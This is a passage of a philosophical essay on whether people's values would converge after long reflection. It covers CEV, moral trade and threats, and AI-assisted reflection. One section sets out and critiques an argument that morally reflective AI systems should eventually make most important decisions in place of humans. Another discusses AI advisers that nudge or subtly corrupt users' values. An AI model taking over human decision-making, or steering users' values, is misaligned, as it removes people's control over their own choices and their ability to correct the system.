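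An anti-realist can therefore lose more than time by reflecting. A person with no firm views about the future has little to lose by following an open-minded procedure, but someone who has organised her life around a conviction risks exchanging it for the outcome of a procedure whose details were partly arbitrary. Gloor also points out that people reflecting in a safe and comfortable environment might form different priorities from people surrounded by urgent problems, and neither setting is neutral.

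However, he recognises that intelligent and decent people have often failed to notice moral catastrophes, and that later discoveries may show that people today have misunderstood their options. These are strong reasons for someone like Marta to be wary of treating confidence, which slaveholders in earlier centuries also had, as a sign that she has reflected enough.

Carlsmith's remaining objection, which he calls passivity, explains why some choices can't wait for further reflection. He imagines someone who believes that a thing is good if she would think it good with full information. She then gets full information and asks whether pleasure is good. Since she now has full information, the answer depends on whether she thinks it good. But she thinks it good only if she would think it good with full information, which brings her back to the same question. She can break the circle only by forming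 a judgement of her own.

This does not affect every version of idealising subjectivism. If value depends on what the informed person desires, she may find that she desires pleasure. But Carlsmith thinks the example shows that subjectivists have inherited the realists' habit of treating every decision as an attempt to match some external standard. For the subjectivist, the standard is a hypothetical self, who is in turn trying to match another hypothetical self. He thinks that at some point a person has to decide what to value without trying to find out what she would decide.

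Carlsmith even thinks that people may reject their idealised selves. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that this would be one more fact about the friend, who would still have to choose how to respond to it. On this view, an idealised self is an advisor whom a person may decide to trust, perhaps more than she trusts herself, but whose advice does not bind her. He compares this view to existentialism, which emphasises people's responsibility for creating their own values.

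One objection is that such a choice would be arbitrary, like taking one of two identical tins from a shelf. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete answer, but notes that a person who commits herself to a value cares very much which one she chooses, while someone choosing between identical tins doesn't. Realists will not find this enough, and can reply that caring about a choice doesn't make it a good one. Carlsmith also suggests that these choices are in a sense infallible. That is an odd description, as it would be of someone's taste for coffee, because there is nothing for either to be wrong about.

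If Marta has reached the choice between V and W, she may learn nothing more from further reflection of the same kind. She could commit to one weight, look for a third future that both versions of her would accept, or leave the question to somebody else. But she can't treat the choice as already made and wait to learn the result.

### Anti-realists who reject idealised selves

Other anti-realists can accept much of this without agreeing that an idealised self determines what is valuable. Many expressivists, including Simon Blackburn, think that moral claims express attitudes but still call some of them true. An expressivist who says that slavery would be wrong whatever anyone thought of it is expressing opposition to slavery in every situation, including one in which her own idealised self approved of it. She can still want more information and fewer prejudices, because she admires people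 who judge in that way. If she learned that her idealised self favoured slavery, she would take that as a reason to distrust the idealisation.

Constructivists also disagree with idealising subjectivists, and with one another. Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from her own evaluative standpoint, combined with the non-evaluative facts. A person can fail to see what follows from her values, but the opinions of a wiser version of her don't settle it. Street's approach would help Francene and Alfred, but Marta's standpoint might not imply any exact weight for suffering. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard argue that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to valuing humanity in herself and in others. If they are right, reflection has a fixed point that doesn't depend on Marta's tastes or on the order in which she hears the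 arguments. They would still have to show that this commitment is specific enough to settle the choice between V and W.

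## Whether people's reflected values would agree, and how to combine them if not

If everyone would reach the same values after reflecting well, an anti-realist could say much of what a realist says, because there would be one answer for everybody. Otherwise, someone has to combine people's differing values, and the method they choose may shape the future as much as the reflection does.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

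*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI system should act only where people's reflected wishes agree. It assumes that programmers know how to give the system any aim they like. Reflected wishes are those people would have "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The system would model the minds of everyone alive, predict how these improvements would change them, and look for wishes that many people would then share.

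Knowing more would correct factual mistakes, such as Alfred's belief that his robot puppy is conscious. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of becoming more the people we wished we were with an imagined man called Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says he decided this because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. He believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's extrapolated wishes, because a Fred who hated less would be horrified by it. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people change one another, and a prediction of how Fred would develop alone in a padded cell would miss this.

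Wishes cohere, in his sense, when many people strongly share them and few strongly oppose them. A wish has less weight if it contradicts the person's other wishes, is hard to predict, or would be hard to explain to the person as she is now. A weak and confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 per cent. He gives no formula, but if confusion reduced each wish in the majority to a tenth of its normal weight, then out of every hundred people, the sixty would have a combined weight of 6 and the ten a combined weight of 10.

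Where people's wishes conflict, the system would mostly hold back. Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that humanity's distant future selves would put enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. The system shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If an answer depends on decisions humanity has yet to make, the system would keep the options open. If it found too little agreement, it would suspend itself or shut down. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of what humanity wants, but they could not try dozens until they liked the result.

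He changed his mind about part of this before publishing it. He decided that the main purpose of the procedure was to let humanity choose a better one, and that a rule requiring wide agreement could make a bad starting point almost impossible to change. He therefore came to see the agreement rules as something humanity might adopt later rather than a fixed part of the starting procedure.

Yudkowsky preferred this to writing a moral theory into the machine because he expected the programmers to get the theory wrong, much as earlier generations were wrong about segregation. A list of ten principles would also leave out whatever its writers forgot. If they remembered safety but forgot liberty, the machine might keep everyone safe by locking them up. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton, 2010), which shares its main title with Yudkowsky's essay, similarly recommends a system that discovers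 what goals people would want on reflection over one that contains a particular moral theory.

CEV could also serve a realist, up to a point. If some moral argument is so compelling that any open-minded person would accept it, the extrapolated people will accept it too. But a moral truth that people would reject however long they thought about it would have no influence on the result. A realist would call that a failure, but an idealising subjectivist would not.

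### Who is included, and how much would cohere

The programmers have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate before anyone's extrapolated wishes can guide them. Yudkowsky would start with the human beings now alive and let them decide whether to add chimpanzees. He includes infants, but they are a difficult case because nothing in the mind of a six-month-old specifically aims at becoming an adult human. Extrapolating only what the infant wants, and not what adults want for it, might produce a very clever infant. He thinks most adults would object to that, which is one of his reasons for extrapolating humanity as a whole instead of giving each individual a separate wish.

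A collective procedure can also turn against a minority. Yudkowsky imagined that only 20 per cent of people are kind or would become kind on reflection. The other 80 per cent might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent conscious beings, or might exclude the kind 20 per cent from the next round. He called this "a real possibility". A correspondent was uncomfortable that nothing in the procedure ruled this out. Yudkowsky attributed this discomfort to a belief in inalienable rights. He answered that a machine could learn about such rights only from people, and that programmers who wrote in a bill of rights themselves would be taking over the world. But he allowed for a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the system off.

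The Last Judge is a sensible precaution, but an odd one if humanity's reflected values are supposed to decide. If the judge stops the system because the outcome is horrifying, one person's present values override everyone's extrapolated ones. A realist can say that the judge may have seen a truth the majority missed, while a subjectivist can say only that the judge, and perhaps the rest of us, would hate to live in that world.

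The system may also have very little to act on. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists as one of the proposal's main problems that human values may not converge. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for optimism. First, many disagreements come from factual mistakes, which the extrapolation would correct. Second, hatreds tend to cancel out because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who wanted good things for everyone, add up. These are good reasons to expect agreement about preventing plagues and wars, but weaker reasons to expect agreement about what to do with a galaxy.

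### Smith and Sobel on fully rational desires

Michael Smith, whose ideal advisor is a fully rational version of the person who needs advice, once expected far more agreement than this. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he claimed that all fully rational people would want the same things, and that if they would not, nobody would have any reasons for action. Sobel rejected both claims in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999).

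For Smith, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates well, which includes imagining her options vividly and making her desires coherent. The definition doesn't require any particular desires. If it did, his claim would be trivial, because anyone who lacked them would count as irrational.

People have different tastes, and Smith allows for this by treating a person's tastes as part of her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that if he preferred wine he would have a reason to visit a good wine bar. Everyone can then agree about what to do in each set of circumstances. Sobel thinks this works for tastes but not for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Someone who dislikes spinach is happy to eat it if she comes to like it, but someone who opposes cruelty doesn't want to be cruel even if she comes to enjoy it. For Smith to be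 right, fully rational people would have to agree about which of their preferences are ideals and also share every ideal, down to personal ones such as always dressing fashionably. Marta's concern about suffering is an ideal, since she wouldn't want a future full of agony even if she stopped minding it.

The agreement Smith has in mind would not prevent conflict either. Two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves want the same thing in his sense, but they can't both have it.

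Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement. Sobel replies that it has mostly done so among people who already shared a moral vocabulary, and often with the help of bad arguments or force. He adds that Smith needs agreement among all possible rational agents, not just actual ones, since otherwise people could make themselves right by killing those who disagreed. On Smith's side, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), a philosophy blog post, suggests that coherent sets of desires are as likely to converge as coherent sets of a priori beliefs. That may be true, but mathematicians who disagree can check each other's proofs, and it is hard to see a similar check for desires.

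Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) called his original defence of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's premises carefully and find grounds to reject them. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks that right acts are those permitted by principles nobody could reasonably reject. Smith would already have to know what is desirable to say that one of them began from unreasonable premises. But agreement among ideal reasoners was meant to establish what is desirable, so his argument was circular.

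Smith now argues for a more limited agreement, starting from what an agent is. Agents form beliefs and act on their desires, and some do this better than others, just as some parasites are better than others at living off their hosts. The best agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do, even if circumstances changed. An agent can't do this reliably if her later desires might wreck her plans or other people might interfere. Smith concludes that all ideal agents would want everyone to be able to learn and to satisfy their desires, and would want not to interfere with one another.

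David Enoch has objected to similar theories by asking why anyone should care about being a good agent rather than good at something slightly different. Even if Smith can answer this, the two shared desires would not settle most of the choices a long reflection is for. Wanting to help everyone doesn't determine how many people there should be, so ideal agents could still disagree about World A and World B.

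Sobel answers the other claim more simply. If he prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, he has a reason to choose chocolate, whatever other rational people would want. It would be very strange if he had no reason to avoid pain just because someone else had different desires. This seems right, and it matters for anti-realists because it means Marta's values don't lose their authority for her when she learns that other people would never share them.

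### The argument against expecting convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to accurately understand what makes a future good and be motivated to bring such a future about. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. They assume reasonably good conditions, where the best futures haven't already been put out of reach by, for example, an early lock-in.

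Reflection can change what people do only to the extent that they are, or become, motivated to do good *de dicto*, which means wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she is motivated *de dicto*, she would switch after learning that something else was better. If she would carry on anyway, she is motivated to do good *de re*, which means that she wants a particular good thing. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that few people have much *de dicto* motivation. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner may believe that after long ethical reflection she would spend the money on strangers, but she will probably still buy the present.

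They don't find present agreement very encouraging, because people with very different views all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences are good for people can both support curing malaria. With far better technology, the hedonist might want to create minds in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. The other person might think such minds nearly worthless.

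People may also agree now only because they have reflected so little. Two walkers who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres each, but after a hundred miles a small difference in direction will put them far apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as at least partly a random walk from a common origin.

People reflecting on their values may be like walkers who drift apart if they step at random, but stay close if something keeps pulling them towards the same point. If two walkers start together and each takes one-metre steps in random directions, the typical distance between them (the root mean square) is about 14 metres after 100 steps and 141 metres after 10,000. If something also draws each of them a tenth of the way back towards the same point before each step, the distance levels off at a little over 3 metres. For a realist, the moral truth might provide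 this pull. An anti-realist would have to look for it in something else that people share, such as human psychology. The central argument of *Convergence and Compromise* is that neither is likely to be enough to make people's values converge.

If moral realism is true, people's reflected values seem more likely to converge than if it is false, because good arguments could lead people to the same correct beliefs. But people would also be less likely to want to do what they agreed was best, because a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want is likely to be far from what they want. Most people would probably find it weird or even alien. They might then refuse to act on it, or avoid learning it if they knew that believing it would change how they acted.

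This argument depends heavily on the claim that the moral truth would seem alien, which MacAskill and Moorhouse defend only briefly. The claim is plausible if the truth is that humanity ought to build World B. It is less plausible on a naturalist view like Railton's, which bases people's good on their own informed wishes, or on MacAskill's favoured view, where good experiences might draw people towards the truth and make them want it.

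Among anti-realist views, the paper concentrates on subjectivism, which ties what is valuable for a person much more closely to what she already wants. This makes motivation less of a problem, but gives less reason to expect agreement. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another for a person if she now prefers it. People's current preferences conflict, so a future society can't converge on all of them.

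Idealising subjectivism offers more hope of agreement, because people who disagree now might still agree after idealisation. If there were one objectively correct way to idealise everybody, that might ensure agreement. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct, so it would be strange for them to make an exception for an idealisation procedure. If each person instead reflects in the way she prefers, disagreement could come from two sources.

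The first is that values have many details left to fill in, which the paper calls free parameters. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They must still agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences contain the most of it, including experiences that nobody has had yet. If no fact about the experiences makes some of them better, only the two people's own reactions can decide which are better. The paper compares the chance of agreement to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. Even if the odds were much better, with a 70 per cent chance of agreement on each of ten independent questions, the chance of agreement on all ten would be under 3 per cent.

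The second source is the reflection procedure. People may differ in how much they trust intuitions compared with simple theories, which arguments persuade them, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Marta's two endpoints differed only because she heard two arguments in a different order, and two people would usually differ in much more than that.

This is a convincing argument that anti-realists shouldn't expect exact agreement. Disagreement would do much harm only if people's reflected values are fussy, so that a near miss loses most of the value. Two people with easygoing values could disagree about the nature of happiness and still both be delighted with the same common-sense utopia. MacAskill expects that if there were almost no convergence, his own reflected values would be closer to present-day common sense and he would have less at stake.

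Many people hold an intermediate view, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this less plausible than either extreme. If shared human preferences are too vague to settle the details, something about the world would have to make people converge, and it would probably make other kinds of minds converge too.

*Convergence and Compromise* also gives MacAskill's estimate that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1 per cent. Both figures are personal judgements, and both are averages over many possible outcomes, so they don't describe a typical future. Most of the two authors' optimism comes from the possibility that people who disagree will trade.

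### A weekend of deliberation

Political scientists have measured what happens when people reflect for a few days, though nobody has observed thousands of years of reflection. From 19 to 22 September 2019, Stanford's *America in One Room* brought together a representative sample of 523 registered voters, who answered the same detailed questionnaire before and after. According to the slides for *How Polarized is America . . . Really?*, a panel on the experiment, the voters came from 47 states, received balanced information, questioned experts who disagreed, and talked in groups with neutral moderators. A control group of 844 people did not take part in the discussions.

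*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the participants' views on policy became much less polarised across the five issues they discussed, and that their hostility towards the other party fell considerably. Because the control group answered the same questions, the researchers could separate the effects of the event from those of the week's news.

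The main results don't show whether people changed their factual beliefs or their values, because an opinion about policy depends on both. Someone who drops her opposition to a higher minimum wage may have learned that it would eliminate fewer jobs than she feared, or she may have come to care more about people on low pay. Hostility also fell, but people can think better of their opponents without wanting the same future. The changes may not have lasted either. A lesson about the experiment on PolicyEd, an educational website, includes a question about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". If most of them did, the weekend is better evidence that conditions affect opinions than that reflection brings values together.

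### What disagreement means for each side

If reflection leaves two groups as divided as Marta and Joel, a realist has a reason to keep looking for evidence or arguments that one group has missed. The groups may also want a compromise in the meantime, so that whichever group has the correct view controls at least part of the future.

If subjectivism is true, groups can disagree after reflection without any of them being mistaken. In that case they would be negotiating, and a procedure for negotiation needs a different justification from a procedure for inquiry. They could not defend a vote or a market on the grounds that it tends to find the right answer, because each group would already have the right answer for itself.

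### When moral trade works

People trade for moral reasons when they exchange things to make the world better by their own standards. If one person cares a lot about recycling and her neighbour cares a lot about litter, she can agree to stop littering if he agrees to recycle, and neither has to change the other's mind.

On a larger scale, imagine a thousand galaxies, with Homesteaders and Expanders each controlling half of each galaxy. Homesteaders want the Milky Way to be a free, happy and beautiful home for humanity, and don't care about the other galaxies. Expanders want as many happy lives as possible and don't mind where they are. For simplicity, suppose each group's success is proportional to its share of the galaxies it cares about.

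| Arrangement | Homesteaders get | Expanders get |
|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps half of every galaxy | 50% of what they want | 50% of what they want |
| Homesteaders take the Milky Way and Expanders take the rest | 100% | 99.9% |

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar deal between people with common-sense values ("Homesteaders") and total utilitarians ("Expanders"). Even if Expanders began with only 1 per cent of each galaxy, they could do well from the deal, because Homesteaders would want that last 1 per cent of the Milky Way and could offer hundreds of galaxies they had no use for in exchange. Both groups would endorse the deal on reflection, so a procedure like CEV could in principle find agreement about what to do even where people's ultimate aims conflict.

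### When it fails

Two other groups might care about every galaxy equally, one wanting as many blissful minds as possible and the other as many wise minds as possible. If each group's best use of a galaxy is worthless to the other, each gets 50 per cent and no exchange can improve on that.

A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could try creating minds that are both blissful and wise. Suppose each group values a galaxy of such minds at a fraction *h* of its ideal galaxy. Filling every galaxy with these minds is better for both groups than dividing the galaxies equally only if *h* is more than 0.5. If *h* is 0.9, for example, each group gets 90% of the value it would get from controlling everything, rather than half. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these combinations hybrid goods. They expect few good ones when both groups value resources in proportion to their quantity and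 each has a very specific idea of the best way to use them. Similar values can also make trade harder. Two groups that care above all about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer a group that cares about forests.

Threats are a more serious problem. Suppose Carers and Collectors have 500 galaxies each. Carers count each galaxy of happy people as +1 and each galaxy of suffering as −10. Collectors care only about owning untouched galaxies and count each one as +1. Collectors threaten to fill 60 of their own galaxies with suffering unless Carers hand over 300.

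| Outcome | Value to Carers | Value to Collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 500 | 500 |
| Carers give in | 200 | 800 |
| Carers refuse and Collectors carry out the threat | −100 | 440 |

Once Collectors have committed themselves to the threat, Carers do better by giving in, though they lose most of what they had. If they refuse, Collectors need to carry out the threat in only 6 per cent of the galaxies to make the future worse than nothing for Carers. Carers would be safer if everyone knew that they never gave in, because Collectors lose by carrying out the threat. But if Collectors wrongly expected Carers to give in, both sides would suffer.

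If nobody carries out such threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect trade to lead to a mostly great future on views that put a ceiling on value, but usually not on views where value keeps growing in proportion to resources. If people carry out some threats, the prospects are good only on views that have a ceiling, subtract bad things from good ones before applying it, and don't give bad things much more weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would accept a law against threats or that such a law would be stable, and they acknowledge that they haven't studied the problem in depth.

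### Why an anti-realist would include other people

A realist can value other people as sources of evidence about what is valuable. For an idealising subjectivist, other people's reflected values don't determine what is valuable for her, so she may wonder why she shouldn't try to control the future herself. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer partly with arithmetic. Suppose someone has a billionth of the world's power and is on course to get a hundred-millionth of the value she could get with all of it. If she spent her life multiplying her power by a hundred, she might raise her share of that value to a millionth. They think she could do more good by acting as if broad agreement were possible. This argument gives ordinary people a reason for restraint, but it doesn't give the same reason to someone who already has a tenth of the world's power.

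Such a person may still have reasons of her own to include others. She may care whether they get what they want, as Yudkowsky says he does. If she leaves them out, they have a motive to fight her for control. Yudkowsky also suggests a test of fairness, in which al-Qaeda programmers are building a superintelligent AI and are sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They won't adopt an opponent's values on his advice, but he can usefully advise them to distrust their present convictions and extrapolate everyone's wishes, as they would want him to do. This is good advice for people who are unsure of themselves and don't know who will end up in control. It won't persuade someone who is confident of both her values and her victory, and a subjectivist can't always tell her that she has made a mistake.

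Bargaining also tends to favour powerful people, because the terms depend on what each side would have without a deal. Enslaved people negotiating with their owners would begin with almost nothing. Voting gives everyone equal power but doesn't account for how much each person cares. If Homesteaders were 60 per cent of voters and slightly preferred to leave distant galaxies empty, they could ban nearly everything Expanders wanted. A subjectivist who wants fair starting shares or protection for minorities has to rely on her own concern for fairness and persuade others to share it.

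Animals, possible people and powerless digital minds can't vote, bargain or protest, so their interests will count only if someone who can do so cares about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a small minority could be enough. If most people were merely indifferent to digital minds and would give up little by treating them well, the few who cared could offer the others something in exchange for doing so.

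## How long reflection should take and who should do it

The proposed length of a reflection has fallen from a million years to a few months. In January 2018 MacAskill suggested 10,000 years to Wiblin and Harris, and in September he told the Future of Life Institute that it might be a million. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection lists later figures. In 2019 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested thousands or millions of years, and the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, suggested perhaps tens of thousands. Ord wrote "centuries (or more)" in 2020. MacAskill points out that humanity may have billions of years ahead of it, which would leave time for a long reflection but doesn't establish how long one needs to be.

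By 2026, AI had made much shorter periods seem possible. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society would be well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, without having decided which one. He thinks superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that the reflection might be short in calendar time. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now treat a few weeks or months as a serious possibility.

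For a realist, the time that reflection takes is only a drawback. If a machine could find the moral truth T quickly and people could trust its answer, there would be no reason to keep reflecting. For an idealising subjectivist, the stopping rule is part of the procedure R that defines the answer, so a shorter reflection might produce different values. A computer that ran the whole procedure very quickly would avoid this problem. Subjectivists therefore need to know whether a machine can run the whole procedure or whether people have to go through some of it themselves.

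### Learning facts and changing values

Torges thinks the shorter estimates confuse two activities. One is learning, which means forming more accurate beliefs about anything where there is a fact of the matter. AI systems could produce evidence and arguments very quickly and in parallel. People would need longer to understand the results, but they could defer to the systems at once. He expects most people to do so, because the systems would keep proving right and those who deferred quickly would do better than those who didn't.

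The other activity is becoming, or changing what one values and how one decides. Here he thinks AI can help much less. He imagines that an AI system runs a vast number of simulations of him and then gives him one of these reports:

- With more reflection, he would come to value maximising a particular crystalline structure.
- With more meditation, he would see the world as perfect and in no need of change.
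- As a more whole person, he would realise that his thirst for revenge was getting in the way of a good life.
- With deeper thought, he would see the moral truth, which requires him to let the AI replace everything he loves with supercomputers that run quadrillions of extremely happy beings.

After hearing the report, he still wouldn't care about crystals and would still want revenge. Only the experiences that lead to the new values could change him, and he has not had them. He thinks those experiences take about as long as a human life.

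The reports differ in whether they connect with something the person already wants. If someone already wants a good life, it helps him to hear that revenge is spoiling it, just as it helps the dehydrated Lonnie to hear that milk will make him feel worse. He could cancel his plans for revenge that afternoon, even if the wish took years to fade. The report about crystals has no connection with anything he wants now. So AI could speed up the part of becoming in which people discover that one of their desires defeats another.

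An idealising subjectivist could also object that Torges has only shown what he values now. If the right procedure would lead him to value crystals, then crystals are valuable for him even though he feels nothing for them now. Torges's answer relies on Carlsmith's argument that no procedure is privileged and people have to choose one. A subjectivist who thought she had found the right procedure could accept the machine's report as correct without waiting to be moved by it.

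Torges also considers a prediction such as "You will reflect and then choose X", which is accurate only if it stays true after he hears it. Either he would have chosen X anyway, or hearing the prediction made him choose X, in which case the machine has decided for him. He thinks neither case speeds up his reflection. He seems to dismiss the prediction too quickly, because someone who learns on Monday that ten years of thought would lead her to X could choose X on Tuesday. She would have the decision without the understanding, which may be enough if she has to vote on something that week, but not if she wanted to become the kind of person who makes that choice for her own reasons.

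His limit of a human lifetime also assumes a biological brain. A digital copy of Marta running a thousand times as fast could live through fifty years in about eighteen days. A realist could send out many copies and study the arguments they brought back. For a subjectivist, the copy's new values may belong only to the copy, and Marta would be in the same position as Torges with his report. She could become digital herself, but people wanted to reflect before making that kind of change to human nature.

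Torges concedes that if there are moral facts and people want to know them, AI could considerably speed up their discovery. He adds that people might find the facts abhorrent and not want to act on them, which is a problem for any realist. Even so, faster discovery would remove much of the realist's reason for wanting reflection to last thousands of years. But on MacAskill's favoured kind of realism, somebody might have to live through the relevant experiences even to learn the facts.

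### The case for handing decisions to AI

Torges gives AI systems the role of a mentor, coach or friend. Five months earlier, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argued that they should eventually make most of the important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog would first require them to show strong evidence of having no hidden aims, do philosophy well, keep stable preferences, remain willing to revise their values for good reasons, and be far more intelligent than people. They would also have to succeed at smaller tasks first, such as running a company. If they were given this power early, people should ideally have a legal way to take it back.

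The argument has four main premises:

1. AI systems could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than human decision-makers.
2. Morally reflective AI systems are more likely than people to find the right answers to moral questions.
3. If people only took advice from these systems, they would ignore much of the most important advice.
4. Human values will change dramatically over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in.

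Premise 1 does not require moral realism. An anti-realist may want a fast and intelligent system to prevent a war over distant galaxies, and she may prefer an honest and kind one because she herself values honesty and kindness.

Premise 2 requires realism as it stands, but Bentham's Bulldog offers a substitute. If there are no moral facts, the AI systems should decide as a parliament would, with each moral theory holding seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. For example, half the seats might go to the total view, 30 per cent to a view on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20 per cent to critical-level views. The argument then relies on the systems' ability to carry out a compromise among people's reflected values, rather than on their knowing better than people what is valuable. This version faces all the difficulties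 of choosing a reflection procedure and a voting rule.

The blogger guesses that this compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a future without a handoff would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The second guess is very important to the anti-realist version of the case. If it is right, a handoff with a one in ten chance of producing the compromise, and otherwise producing nothing of value, would still be better than leaving humans in charge. The main support for this guess is that people seldom try to do what is best and that an advanced civilisation could waste a great deal. Those are reasons to expect some loss, but they don't establish its size.

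To support premise 3, the essay compares human control to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong usually keep eating it, and they would probably ignore advice to help wild animals or digital minds too. The chess comparison works well if there is a moral truth, since the beginner and Carlsen are both trying to win. If subjectivism is true, the veto is more like a homeowner's right to reject an architect's design. The architect knows far more about buildings, but the design can still be wrong for the homeowner. A subjectivist can accept a weaker version of premise 3, because people also fail to act on the values they hold after reflection. She would want help with her weakness of will but would object if the system overruled values she had considered and kept.

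Bentham's Bulldog also considers someone who fears that reflection would make her values too systematic. She might not want a consistent answer to every strange case in population ethics. According to the essay, if rationality requires coherence, she should welcome it, and if it doesn't, AI systems that are good at philosophy won't give coherence much weight either. This reply works better for a realist about rationality than for a subjectivist. If the importance of coherence varies from person to person, an AI system can't tell how much of it suits her just by being good at philosophy, and a system that has learned from philosophers may have picked up their preference for coherence.

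A common worry is that a handoff would disenfranchise humanity. The blogger answers that nearly all future beings may be digital, and that giving them political rights would itself produce a handoff, since they would outnumber humans. This argument doesn't require realism either, but it does require concern for digital minds. It would give someone who lacked that concern even after reflection no reason to share political power with them.

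### A delegate with the person's own values

An anti-realist can more readily accept delegating reflection to a system if it extrapolates her values and acts on the result, much as a lawyer with power of attorney acts for a client. A realist could send everyone to the same expert, because the moral truth is the same for everyone. Subjectivists would need a separate delegate for each person, or one system that kept their values separate and represented each person in bargaining.

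Torges points out that someone who hands over the decision still faces a difficult choice beforehand. She has to choose whether her delegate should serve her present values, the values she would come to have, or the moral facts, whether she likes them or not. She cannot delegate that choice without first choosing whom to trust with it.

Marta could also delegate some choices and keep others. Her two idealised selves both preferred future P to future Q, so her delegate could choose P immediately. They disagreed about V and W, so it could bring that choice back to her and explain what the disagreement depended on. A delegate that acted only where all the procedures she found reasonable agreed would save her most of the work and leave her time for the questions that needed it. She would still have to say which procedures were reasonable, and if she accepted very different ones, the delegate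 would return nearly every choice to her.

Some anti-realists would not be satisfied with this. A constructivist who thinks that moral authority comes from people's own reasoning may want them to work through at least the basic principles themselves. An error theorist can delegate for any reason, since she thinks there is no correct answer to miss.

### How advisers could corrupt values

Wei Dai worries that even AI systems that try to help could corrupt human values or lead people to false conclusions. They might change people's circumstances faster than their moral judgement can adapt. They might search for what a person likes best and find something that merely exploits a quirk of her brain, as an addictive game does. If she asked for moral arguments, they could give her one that was extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai would prefer to pause AI development and enhance human intelligence.

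Realists and subjectivists mean different things by "corrupting" someone's values. For a realist, an adviser corrupts a person's values by moving them away from the moral truth, or by making her worse at recognising the reasons that would lead her to it. A subjectivist has no independent moral truth to appeal to, so she defines corruption as a change that the right reflection procedure would not have produced. She therefore can't identify corruption until she knows what kinds of influence the right procedure allows.

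Suppose an AI adviser gives Marta the two arguments she still had to consider, one about agony and one about mountaineers. Its developers trained it on users' ratings, and users enjoy the conversation more when it begins with mountaineers. The adviser therefore presents that argument first, and Marta ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8. The adviser has told her nothing false and aims only to be helpful.

If T is 0.5, a realist should say the adviser has improved Marta's view, though only by luck, since users' enjoyment has nothing to do with T. If T is 0.9, the adviser has made her view worse. A subjectivist has to ask whether Marta would accept a procedure in which strangers' ratings determined the order of her arguments. If she would be angry to learn of it, the adviser has corrupted her values, even if a realist would call the result an improvement. If she wouldn't mind, the ratings may just be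 one of the many accidents that shape people's values. Marta could also approve of every step that led her to 0.2. A subjectivist would then have no complaint, but a realist who knew T was 0.9 would think she had gone badly wrong.

The problem grows when one adviser has a billion users. If it presents the arguments to all of them in the same order, their opinions may move closer together, and a realist could mistake this for independent people discovering the truth. Condorcet's theorem wouldn't support that conclusion, because it assumes that people judge independently. A subjectivist would worry that people whose values would have differed after reflection now share the adviser's habits. Both have reason to want several advisers, trained by different people in different ways. A realist could use disagreement among them to find mistakes, and Marta could learn which of her conclusions depended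 on which adviser she had asked.

In a February 2026 interview, MacAskill told Wiblin that he expects people to hand more and more of their decisions to AI advisers as they come to trust them. A handful of companies now decide how those advisers use their discretion. MacAskill doesn't want the advisers to promote a particular moral view, but he would give them some broad concern for others and let them nudge people in certain cases. One such case is when the user would judge the nudge to be better for her if she were able to reflect on it. A subjectivist should like this standard. But to apply it, the adviser needs some idea of how she would reflect, so whoever trains the adviser has to choose a reflection procedure for her without knowing her.

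### Five hundred generations

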